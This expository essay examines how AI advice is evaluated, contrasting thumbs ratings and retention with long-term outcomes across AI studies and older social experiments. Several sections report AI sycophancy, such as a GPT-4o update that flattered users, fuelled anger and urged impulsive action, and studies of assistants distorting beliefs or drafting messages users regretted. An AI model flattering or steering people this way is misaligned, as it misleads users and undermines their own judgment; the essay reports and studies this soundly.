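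Finally, a company counts only the people who stay and respond. Suppose 1,000 clerks follow the same advice, which turns out well for 600 of them and badly for 400. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second send a rating, the company receives 60 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down, which is 88% approval for advice that worked for 60% of people. If disappointed people were more likely to respond, the approval rate would instead understate how often the advice worked.

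Counting return visits has a similar problem. Ana may stop using the assistant because she is busy with her course, and the company will count her as a lost user. It will also count a clerk as retained if he asks the same question every week because he can't decide. Measuring later captures more of the benefits that take time to appear and makes early drawbacks less likely to mislead the company. But more people will have stopped using the assistant by then, so those who remain may be less representative.

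### Flattery and ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on thumbs ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but A/B tests suggested that users liked it, so OpenAI released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a company statement admitting that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

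OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. An experiment can show whether people prefer flattering advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing 11 models, which endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

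They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic model or one that did not endorse their behaviour. Those who talked with the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the adviser that gave them.

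A company that trained on these ratings, or on return visits, would make its assistant more flattering. It is less clear whether people's lives would go worse as a result. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship just after the conversation, so this too is an early signal. They did not check later whether anyone had apologised or whether it helped. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The comparison model also disapproved of what people had done, so it was not neutral. The researchers had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

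### Approval and regret in 1.5 million conversations

For evidence from ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often an assistant might lead people away from their own values. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

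- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgments are not authentically their own, or
- their actions do not fit their values.

An assistant could do any of these to Ana by convincing her that every nursing graduate finds a job right away, leading her to give pay more weight than she really thinks it deserves, or writing a resignation letter that she sends even though it doesn't say what she wanted to tell her employer.

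It is seldom clear from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could produce one of these results, whether or not it does. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control does harm only if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interest. One Claude model screened the conversations, and a stronger one graded the remaining ones from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

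Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health, compared with less than 1% on software development. An assistant's ratings therefore most need checking on questions about how to live.

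Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have actually happened. Some people had sent messages written by the assistant to partners, former partners or relatives, and then came back upset. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers found signs of such actions in 0.018% of the December conversations. The rated conversations with these signs had an approval rate well below average. But when people had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, approval was above average, and most of them still held the belief.

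This suggests that a rating can reflect a bad result if the person discovers it before giving the rating. But the researchers used regret as one of the signs of a harmful action, so low ratings for those conversations were to be expected and are weaker evidence than they seem. They also studied each conversation separately, so they would not have counted someone who regretted the assistant's advice a month later and never mentioned it in the same chat. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

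The high ratings also do not prove that people approve of being led astray, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive answer. Sharma and colleagues say the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not think deferring is bad in itself. Ana might sensibly let the assistant choose between two similar courses to save time. But a conversation in which she regularly hands over significant decisions could count as moderate potential, even if she would be happy with every decision fifteen years later.

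The researchers also tested whether training would strengthen the pattern. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So this preference model did not favour disempowering answers, as the users who gave thumbs up appeared to, but it did little to filter them out either.

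### Seeing one's own reliance

People usually rate one answer or one conversation at a time, but reliance on an assistant may become visible only over hundreds of conversations. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this reliance with a tool that showed people a summary of their own history. They say people use a model as an oracle when they ask it for a judgment, an interpretation, a decision or a finished message on a personal matter. "Should I retrain as a nurse?" would be an oracle question, while "What should I consider before I retrain?" would not.

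Fifty-two American users of ChatGPT or Claude let the tool classify their past messages, about 140,000 in all, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose over that period. Before seeing their results, the participants ranked the ways they thought they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking.

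After seeing the summary, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. When asked for one change they would make, 19 wrote that they planned to rely on it less in this way. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

So nearly half were unhappy with how much they used AI, although they had chosen to use it every time. The group was small and limited to people willing to share their histories, and the summary described oracle use to them as asking AI to "tell me what to think or do", which might make anyone uneasy. The researchers did not check whether these people later changed their habits, or whether the advice they had received was any good. Ana could wish she had asked the assistant less often and still have become a nurse because of its help.

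In another part of the study, Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of answers. One answer in each pair told the user what to think or do, and the other came from a model retrained to leave more of the judgment to the user. People favoured the directive answers when asked which they preferred, but the less directive ones when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation". A standard reward model also scored the directive answers higher.

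The ranking changed even though nobody had waited any longer, so a company could improve its signals somewhat by asking a different question. But people answering the second question are predicting what will help them, and the study did not test whether the less directive answers led to better thinking. Ana might also have good reason to prefer a direct answer when the application is due tomorrow.

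### Alignment myopia and the lesson of retention

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a general argument against tuning assistants on early signals. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing narrowly on what people prefer at the moment, with too little attention to later consequences. They argue that current training methods assume these preferences are a reliable guide to what will benefit people over time, and that this assumption is weakest for assistants that people use repeatedly, because small effects can accumulate.

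One review of research on four areas of life finds the same imbalance in each: thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. Ratings capture the quick benefits of using AI, such as saving effort or feeling understood, but miss the possible harms, which build up slowly. For example, the review cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive at first but then gradually lost expertise.

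The review also includes evidence of lasting benefits. People who practise a difficult conversation with an assistant can be more confident when they have the real one, and well-designed tutoring systems can improve learning. The argument therefore does not depend on AI being bad for people in the long run. A company that relies on early ratings will not know whether its assistant strengthens or weakens Ana's ability to study if the ratings look the same in both cases.

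Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see, have already tried the obvious remedy of using later signals. Early systems maximised clicks, views and likes. When researchers and companies realised that these often differed from what users wanted in the longer run, they began to optimise for "long-term value". In practice they mostly used retention and continued engagement as proxies for lasting satisfaction. But people can keep using a product that is bad for them, and Denton and colleagues argue that such measures often fail to address problems such as addiction, or even make them worse.

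The companies had moved h later, but they still measured product use rather than results in people's lives. Retention after fifteen years would be late enough for Ana's plan, but it would not show whether she had become a nurse. An assistant can also affect how people use it. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people each got a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the contradicting one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. With the flattering chatbot, the share grew over the three weeks. The differences are small, but they are a reason for companies to be careful about treating heavier use as evidence of better help.

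Denton and colleagues want developers to measure how people fare over months and years. They acknowledge that such studies are hard to run at scale, and that a late result is hard to attribute to an assistant when so much else has happened to the person. Some researchers have nonetheless run trials with follow-up, and others have tried to avoid the wait by training models on simulated hindsight.

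### What ratings get right, and what written principles add

Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". If the assistant gives Ana a dead link or misunderstands her question, she will notice immediately. For many requests, such as correcting the grammar of a letter, h and H are almost the same, and her rating is good evidence of whether the help worked. Ratings are least reliable for advice whose results take years, such as advice on whether to retrain.

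Developers can also train a model on written principles, which do not depend on how users react. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so the company does not rely only on human feedback. Training can therefore favour an answer that users would rate poorly. If the principles include being frank about drawbacks, the model can learn to warn Ana about night shifts even if people in her position would rather not hear about them.

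In the document, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate wants, without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage reliance that is not in the user's interest, but reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic also observes that it is easy to make technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", such as media designed to hold attention. These aims are close to what Ana needs, but Anthropic also says it wants people to leave their conversations feeling better off, which is only an early signal.

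Writing down an aim also doesn't show whether the assistant achieves it. When the model revises an answer to serve Ana's long-term good, it predicts what will be good for her, but the revision doesn't test that prediction against what later happens. Denton and colleagues make the related criticism that training on written principles still generally judges isolated answers instead of the effects of long use. Better measurement would not remove the need for such principles. As they also point out, people disagree about what a good life is, so developers who want to serve users' long-term welfare have to say whose welfare they mean, over what period and by whose values.

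## What happens when people who were helped are followed up?

The most direct way to learn what help achieves is to offer it to some people and not to others by lottery, then follow up both groups later. Researchers have done this with AI advice over weeks, and with other kinds of help over months, years and decades.

Even after a fair lottery, some people never take up the offer. Comparing only those who used the help with everyone else would bring back the confounding that the lottery removed, because the keenest people would all be in one group. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Other people drop out before the follow-up, which can distort a trial's results just as uneven responses distort a company's ratings.

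### Personal advice from AI, two to three weeks later

Some trials of AI advice stop measuring on the day the advice ends. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and took the last measurements on the fifth. People's views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was changed during the trial, mainly because they kept using it rather than because it had personal information about them. The trial was too short to show what happened to anyone's relationships.

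The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, ran a larger trial with a longer follow-up. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about that subject. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to discuss it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The rest, the control group, talked to GPT-4o for the same time about their hobbies and interests.

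Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them answered a second survey. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Many people will apparently try something a chatbot suggests whatever the subject, so the value of advice on serious problems cannot explain all of the 75.6%.

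The researchers measured well-being by combining several questionnaires on mood, mental health and satisfaction into one score. At the second survey, the two groups' scores had changed by almost exactly the same amount. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true of those who followed advice about a hobby. People who followed advice may have been more ready to make changes in their lives.

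The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the gap was again the same for hobbies as for personal problems. If the researchers had surveyed only the people who got personal advice, they would have found that a high proportion followed it, and that those who did said they felt better and had rising scores. They might well have concluded that the advice worked.

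A control group also guards against blaming the advice unfairly. Roughly 6 to 8% of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the second survey. Some of them might have blamed the chatbot, but the rate was about the same among those who had talked about hobbies.

In August 2026, Luettgau and colleagues published a new version with 6,474 people and two more models. 山下's *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia, gives its main results:

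| | First version (2025) | New version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed personal advice | 75.6% | 74.6 to 79.3%, depending on the group |
| Followed advice about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Well-being right after the talk | Lower with personal advice than with hobbies | Lower with personal advice than with hobbies |
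| Well-being 2 to 3 weeks later | No difference | No difference |

The versions differ in how they describe the immediate effect. The first version's summary says that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a personal website's summary of the new version, well-being rose in both groups right after the conversation and later fell back. These descriptions are compatible because they use different baselines. People who discussed a problem felt worse than they would have after a chat about hobbies, but somewhat better than they had half an hour earlier. The first version's discussion section already mentions a temporary boost, so someone who read only the summary could easily have been misled.

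The trial gives good evidence that, on average, people feel no better three weeks after one conversation about a problem than after one about hobbies. The margin of error leaves room for only a very small benefit. But the trial provides little evidence about life plans, because three weeks is too soon to see the benefits of a decision like Ana's. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and "following" could mean anything from taking a daily walk to resigning from a job.

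Giving the model people's personal details made a small difference. In the first version, it raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the second survey was slightly higher than among people whose model had no personal details, though no higher than in the hobby group. An assistant that has talked to Ana for a year has far more information about her than this model had about the people it advised, so the trial may understate how much such an assistant could help or harm her.

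### Two weeks without AI

The AI Security Institute's trial tested a single conversation. To study the effects of regular use, researchers can ask people who already rely on an assistant to give it up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

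Over the two weeks, those who gave up AI for longer became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 4% of its members. They also reported seeing more people in person and getting more support from them. But 84.4% of the participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so few were giving up an AI companion. Some said they had started asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the AI.

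Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then, the people who had gone without AI for 14 days also felt more competent and more in control of their own lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither of these two differences was clear when the ban ended, so a study that stopped measuring then would have missed them, even though competence and control bear more directly on a life plan than mood does. Mood and general well-being showed no clear effect at either point.

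These late results are weaker evidence than a lottery would usually provide, because only 442 people answered the last survey. Dropout was also uneven. During the first phase, 14% of the 14-day group left, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but that cannot recover what the missing people would have said. Everyone also knew which group they were in, so people who had just been paid to go two weeks without AI may have reported feeling more capable because they expected to.

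As far as anyone measured, the participants moved neither closer to nor further from any particular long-term aim. Studying with an assistant rather than with classmates might make Ana lonelier and also be the reason she passes her exams. If she instead asked a nurse she knows, as some participants might have done, she would get both advice and a contact in the profession. We can't learn from average loneliness scores which of these matters more to her plan.

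### A month after a breakup

Some trials of AI support for emotional problems run slightly longer. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot designed to help people think differently about a relationship that had ended, measuring distress before the session, a week later and a month later. Among the 173 people who replied at one month, those who had used the chatbot had improved by 9.84 points on a breakup distress scale, compared with 7.26 in the control group.

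About three-quarters of the improvement would therefore have happened without the chatbot. A user who compared how they felt before and after might credit it with all 9.84 points, but its estimated average effect in the trial was 2.58. The chatbot's advantage was also smaller at one month than at one week, although the one-month analysis was exploratory and people who felt better may have been more or less willing to reply.

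In the autumn of 2024, another group of researchers randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates at three institutions to get an AI well-being app called Flourish or join a waiting list for six weeks, according to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the researchers report that the app mainly affected positive feelings, such as calm, and had less effect on negative ones. Students on a waiting list know that they are missing something, which may lower their scores. Students with the app could still use it throughout the measurement period, so the trial shows what six weeks of access did but not whether any effect lasted after they stopped.

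### Six months after a coin toss

None of these trials followed people through a large decision of the kind Ana faces. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, did so in *Heads or Tails* (2021). On his website, he invited people who could not make up their minds to let a virtual coin decide. Over about a year, people tossed more than 20,000 coins on questions ranging from whether to dye their hair to whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

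People did not have to follow the coin toss, and many did not. But those whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to make one. Because the coin was fair, Levitt could use the toss to separate the effect of making a change from the traits of people who tend to make changes.

The method is worth seeing with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that 50% of the people told to change do so, compared with 40% of those told not to. Six months later, the first group is on average 0.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The coin altered the decisions of only one person in ten, so if it affected happiness only through those decisions, those people must have gained an average of

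0.2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 2 points

This is the average effect for people whose decision depended on the coin toss. The estimate doesn't cover people who would have left their jobs, or stayed in them, whatever the result.

Levitt found that, on important questions, people assigned by coin toss to make a change were happier six months later than those assigned to carry on as before. He concluded that people may be too cautious about large changes. Some participants had named a friend or relative who could answer questions about them, and the accounts these friends and relatives gave broadly agreed with the participants' own.

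The result is hard to apply to people in general. Levitt's participants had come across an economist's website and were so evenly torn that they were willing to toss a coin. People who changed and were pleased about it may also have been more willing to answer his emails. Blaming a coin may make a change easier to live with. If so, the coin raised happiness directly, and the division above gives too large an answer. Six months is also too soon to judge a change like Ana's, because she would still be near the start of her training after quitting an office job.

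Still, the study should trouble anyone who evaluates advisers. The coin toss used no information about the person, but it changed what people did and, on average, they were glad. Suppose an assistant tends to encourage hesitant people to go ahead, and six months later they are happier than similar people who never asked. They may be happier because they stopped hesitating, and the assistant's knowledge of nursing courses may have added nothing. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare people advised by the assistant with people who tossed a coin.

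### Children who moved, fifteen years later

The results of Moving to Opportunity, a housing experiment, looked quite different after fifteen years than after five. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government enrolled about 4,600 families living in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery put each family in one of three groups. The first got a voucher towards the rent of a private home in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%, and counsellors helped them find one. The second got an ordinary housing voucher without that condition, and the third got no voucher.

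The early findings disappointed people who hoped that better neighbourhoods would help children learn. In *Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2006), Lisa Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found no significant improvement in the children's reading and maths scores four to seven years after the lottery, either overall or in any age group. Jeffrey Kling, Jeffrey Liebman and Lawrence Katz, in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (2007), found that the parents' mental health had improved but that they were no better off financially. Teenage girls had benefited in several ways, while teenage boys had done worse.

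At that stage the youngest children were still at primary school and could not yet have earned anything. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz later linked the families to tax records and published the results in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016). Among children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, those whose families had been offered the restricted voucher earned on average $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than those whose families had been offered nothing.

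A little under half of the families had used the voucher. As with Levitt's coin, if the offer did nothing for the families who stayed where they were, all of the gain went to those who moved. Dividing the average gain by the share of families who used the voucher gives $3,477 a year for each child who moved, which is 31% of what the comparison group earned. The children who moved young were also more likely to go to college and less likely to become single parents.

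Children who were already teenagers did not gain. Their estimated earnings were slightly lower than those of the comparison group, though the margin of error was wide. Chetty and his colleagues suggest that moving is disruptive but every extra year in a better neighbourhood helps, so teenagers suffer the disruption and have little time left to benefit. An average across all the children would have hidden both results.

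The researchers chose the dividing line at 13 long after the experiment began, and anyone who splits a group in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup in which the treatment seems to work. But they already had a reason to look for an effect of age, because Chetty and Hendren had found, in data on families who moved around the United States, that children did better the longer they spent in a good area. The gains also shrink steadily with age at the time of the move, so they do not depend on the choice of 13. I find the result convincing for that reason, though the exact 31% could easily have been higher or lower.

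Moving house is a far bigger intervention than advice, so we shouldn't expect a conversation to raise earnings by a third. The misleading early test scores matter more for judging help. Test scores are a sensible measure for children, and they are much closer to later success than a thumbs-up is. Yet five years in, they showed no effect, even though the programme was working for the younger children. A government that judged the vouchers on those scores alone would have ended a successful programme.

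The parents' results went the other way. Jens Ludwig and colleagues, in *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (2012), found that 10 to 15 years after the lottery the adults were healthier and more satisfied with their lives but earned no more. The help advanced a mother's plan almost at once if she had moved to feel safe, but had not advanced it after a decade if she had moved to find better work. Many said when they joined that they wanted above all to get away from gangs and drugs, which counts in the programme's favour.

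### Thirty years after the counsellors left

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study followed people for longer than any of these experiments, and it is the best-known case of well-meant help that may have done harm. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, started it in the 1930s. He believed a boy who might become a criminal could stay out of trouble if he had a lasting friendship with an adult who cared about him and could get him other help when he needed it.

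Schools, police officers and welfare agencies in Cambridge and Somerville, two industrial cities next to Boston, suggested boys for the programme. Cabot's staff accepted both boys whom teachers thought average and boys they thought difficult, so that taking part would not mark anyone as a future delinquent. They then matched the boys in pairs by age, intelligence, family background, home life and apparent risk of delinquency. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Some boys left the programme early when caseloads grew too heavy, and later research covers the remaining 506 boys (253 pairs).

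The counselling began in 1939, when the boys were about ten and a half on average, and ended in 1945. Boys received it for an average of about five years. Counsellors visited the families roughly twice a month. They arranged tutoring for more than half the boys and medical or psychiatric care for over a hundred. They sent about a quarter to summer camp and put many in touch with the Boy Scouts, the YMCA and other local groups. The boys in the control group only provided information about themselves.

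Edwin Powers and Helen Witmer published the first full evaluation, *An Experiment in the Prevention of Delinquency*, in 1951. The counsellors believed they had helped most of the boys, and many of the boys agreed. But about as many counselled boys had been to court as boys who were not counselled. Some supporters of the programme thought its benefits might appear once the boys were men.

In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord and her team traced about 95% of the men, who were by then in their forties or early fifties. They searched court, mental hospital, alcohol treatment centre and death records, and sent the men a questionnaire. The records were important because they covered men who did not want to talk to a researcher.

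*A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that nearly equal numbers of men in the two groups had committed a crime. Among those who had, 78% of the counselled men had committed at least one more, compared with 67% of the controls. The counselled men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and they reported more stress-related illness, especially high blood pressure and heart trouble. They tended to have less prestigious jobs and to find their work less satisfying. Among the few dozen men who had died, the counselled ones had died younger. McCord reported no measure on which the counselled men had clearly done better.

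Yet two-thirds of the 113 counselled men who returned the questionnaire said that the programme had helped them. Some thought it had kept them out of prison, and some remembered their counsellor with great affection. They had had three decades to see the results and think about them, so waiting longer does not by itself make people's opinions of help more accurate. Each man knew only the life he had lived and could not see how it would have gone without a counsellor.

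The men's opinions and McCord's records can both be partly right. Fewer than half of the 253 counselled men replied, and those who did may have been the ones who benefited most from the programme. A lonely boy could also have valued his counsellor's company and benefited from it at the time, without it improving his later life. And because the measured effect is an average, the programme could have kept some men out of prison, as long as it harmed others.

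McCord suggested several ways in which counselling could have done harm. The boys might have come to depend on outside help and felt lost when it stopped. They might have taken on their counsellors' middle-class values, which caused trouble at home or at work. The programme might have raised expectations that their later lives did not meet, or taught boys to see themselves as people who needed help. She had no direct test of these explanations. Each could also apply to an assistant that someone consults every day for five years, but nobody has yet shown that any of them does.

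### Was the counselling really harmful?

McCord made many comparisons, and by the usual statistical standard about one in twenty will show a difference even when the groups are really the same, so some of the harms she reported could be due to chance. But chance should favour the counselled men about as often as the controls, and the clear differences all went against the counselled men. However, the seven bad results are not seven independent pieces of evidence, because drinking can lead to crime, illness and bad jobs.

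McCord later reported in *Cures That Harm* (2003) that the harm occurred among boys whose families had cooperated with the programme, and that boys who had received more intensive help for longer did worse relative to their matched partners. This is roughly what we would expect if the programme caused the harm. But staff could have given more time to boys who were already heading for trouble, and the matching could not account for that because it was done before the counselling began.

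Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin offered a more specific explanation in *When Interventions Harm* (1999). They found that much of the damage was among boys whom the programme had sent to summer camp more than once. In their view, boys who spend weeks together at camp can win one another's approval by boasting about breaking rules, which encourages them to break more. If they are right, the visits and tutoring may have done little harm, and the men who praised their counsellors may have been less wrong about them than they seemed. But this evidence has the same weakness, because the programme did not assign places at camp at random.

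A later follow-up did not confirm the finding about early deaths. Brandon Welsh and colleagues searched for the men again and published the results in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention* (2019). By then almost nine in ten of the men had died, so the researchers had far more data than McCord. They found no difference between the groups in length of life, early deaths or causes of death. The difference McCord saw had depended on a small number of men who died young.

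I think the study gives strong evidence that five years of friendly counselling did not produce the large benefits Cabot hoped for, and moderate evidence that it made some of the boys' lives worse. It also shows that thirty years may not be long enough for a final verdict, since an evaluator could reasonably have listed earlier death among the programme's effects in 1978 but no longer in 2019.

### How long has anyone followed AI advice?

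In these older experiments, early signals were wrong in both directions. The test scores in Moving to Opportunity were too pessimistic about the younger children, and the counsellors' impressions in Cambridge and Somerville were too optimistic. An evaluator therefore can't correct early signals by always marking them down or always assuming that benefits will come later. The court records from the 1940s were more accurate than the counsellors' impressions from about the same time, so it also matters what an evaluator measures early and whether there is a control group for comparison.

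No study of AI advice yet has late results to check against its early ones. The longest randomised follow-up after AI advice on a personal problem appears to be the one-month survey in the breakup trial, which tested a specialised chatbot. For general assistants, the longest appears to be two to three weeks, in the study by Luettgau and colleagues. The Flourish trial lasted six weeks, but the students had the app throughout.

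In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again an average of 362.5 days later. Only 439 of them (37.1%) answered the second time, and the researchers used a statistical correction for the missing answers. They found that people who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, which they linked to spending less time with other people. But chatbot use was not assigned at random, and the people who turned to chatbots for company may already have been having a harder year. Companionship is also a different service from advice about retraining.

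Losing so many people in one year suggests that it would be hard to follow Ana for fifteen. McCord and Chetty's team could follow people for long periods because courts, hospitals and tax offices keep records whether or not people answer surveys. A trial of AI advice could do the same if participants agreed at the start to let researchers check records later, for example to see whether they had registered as nurses. This would cost little per person and would not rely on participants' memories of the assistant.

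It would not shorten the wait. Luettgau and colleagues' first trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and they had added two other models by August 2026. A follow-up as long as McCord's would not produce results on GPT-4o's advice until the 2050s, too late to help anyone choose or improve an assistant. Evaluators who want an answer sooner have to estimate the long-term result from something they can measure early.

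## When can an early measure stand in for a late result?

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A cancer trial that waits to see how long patients live may take a decade, so researchers often check whether a drug shrinks tumours and infer from that whether it will prolong life. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early outcome used to estimate an effect on a later one. With a good surrogate for life plans, an evaluator could estimate within a year or two what advice like Ana's will achieve in fifteen.

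An early measure can predict a late outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. Students who buy their textbooks early may be more likely to qualify as nurses, because organised people do both. But an assistant that persuaded every student to buy early would not produce more nurses.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Once we know a person's early outcome, learning whether they had the help should tell us nothing more about their late outcome. Let S be the early outcome, Y the late one, and X whatever was already settled before the help, such as age and savings. The condition is then

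chance of Y, given S, X and help = chance of Y, given S, X and no help

Suppose that Y is whether a clerk who starts a nursing course has registered as a nurse five years later, and S is whether she passed her first-year exams. Of those who pass, 70% eventually register, and of those who fail, 10% do. If these two figures are the same with and without an assistant's help, exam results meet the condition. Suppose also that a trial finds that the help raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%. We can then work out the share who will register:

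- without help, 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%
- with help, 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%

The help adds 6 percentage points, and we can estimate this without waiting five years. But suppose the assistant had done much of the students' coursework, so that only 60% of the helped students who passed went on to register. The second line becomes 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%, so the help did not increase registration, although the estimate based on exam results would still be a gain of 6 points.

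The condition can also fail when the help does no hidden damage. The economist David McKenzie gives an example in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*. A programme in Jordan subsidises the wages of women aged about 22. Some of them would work anyway, some work only while the subsidy lasts, and some never work. Government records show that women who have jobs at 23 and 24 usually still have jobs at 30, but those women would have worked without a subsidy. The programme adds women who work only because of the subsidy, and for them early employment is a much weaker surrogate for employment at 30.

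### The surrogate index

One early outcome is rarely enough to meet Prentice's condition. A course might raise someone's later earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test would miss two of the three. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine many early outcomes into one prediction. Their method needs two groups of people:

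| | Who got the help | Early outcomes | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial sample | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Observational sample | Not recorded | Known | Known |

Researchers first use the observational sample to learn how early outcomes predict the late one. The surrogate index, m(S, X), is the average late outcome among people in that sample with early outcomes S and background X. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the trial. If a lottery decided who got the help, the estimate is

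late effect = average of m(S, X) among the helped − average of m(S, X) among the unhelped

In the nursing example, m is 70% for a student who passed and 10% for one who failed, and the formula gives 46% − 40% = 6 percentage points. When the index is a weighted sum of several early outcomes, researchers can get the same answer by multiplying the help's effect on each outcome by that outcome's weight and adding the results.

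The estimate is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness.* Among people with the same background, who got the help in the trial had nothing to do with how they would have fared. A lottery ensures this.
- *Surrogacy.* The early outcomes together meet Prentice's condition.
- *Comparability.* People with the same early outcomes and background go on to do equally well in both samples. This would fail if earlier nursing students had a bursary that the government has since abolished.

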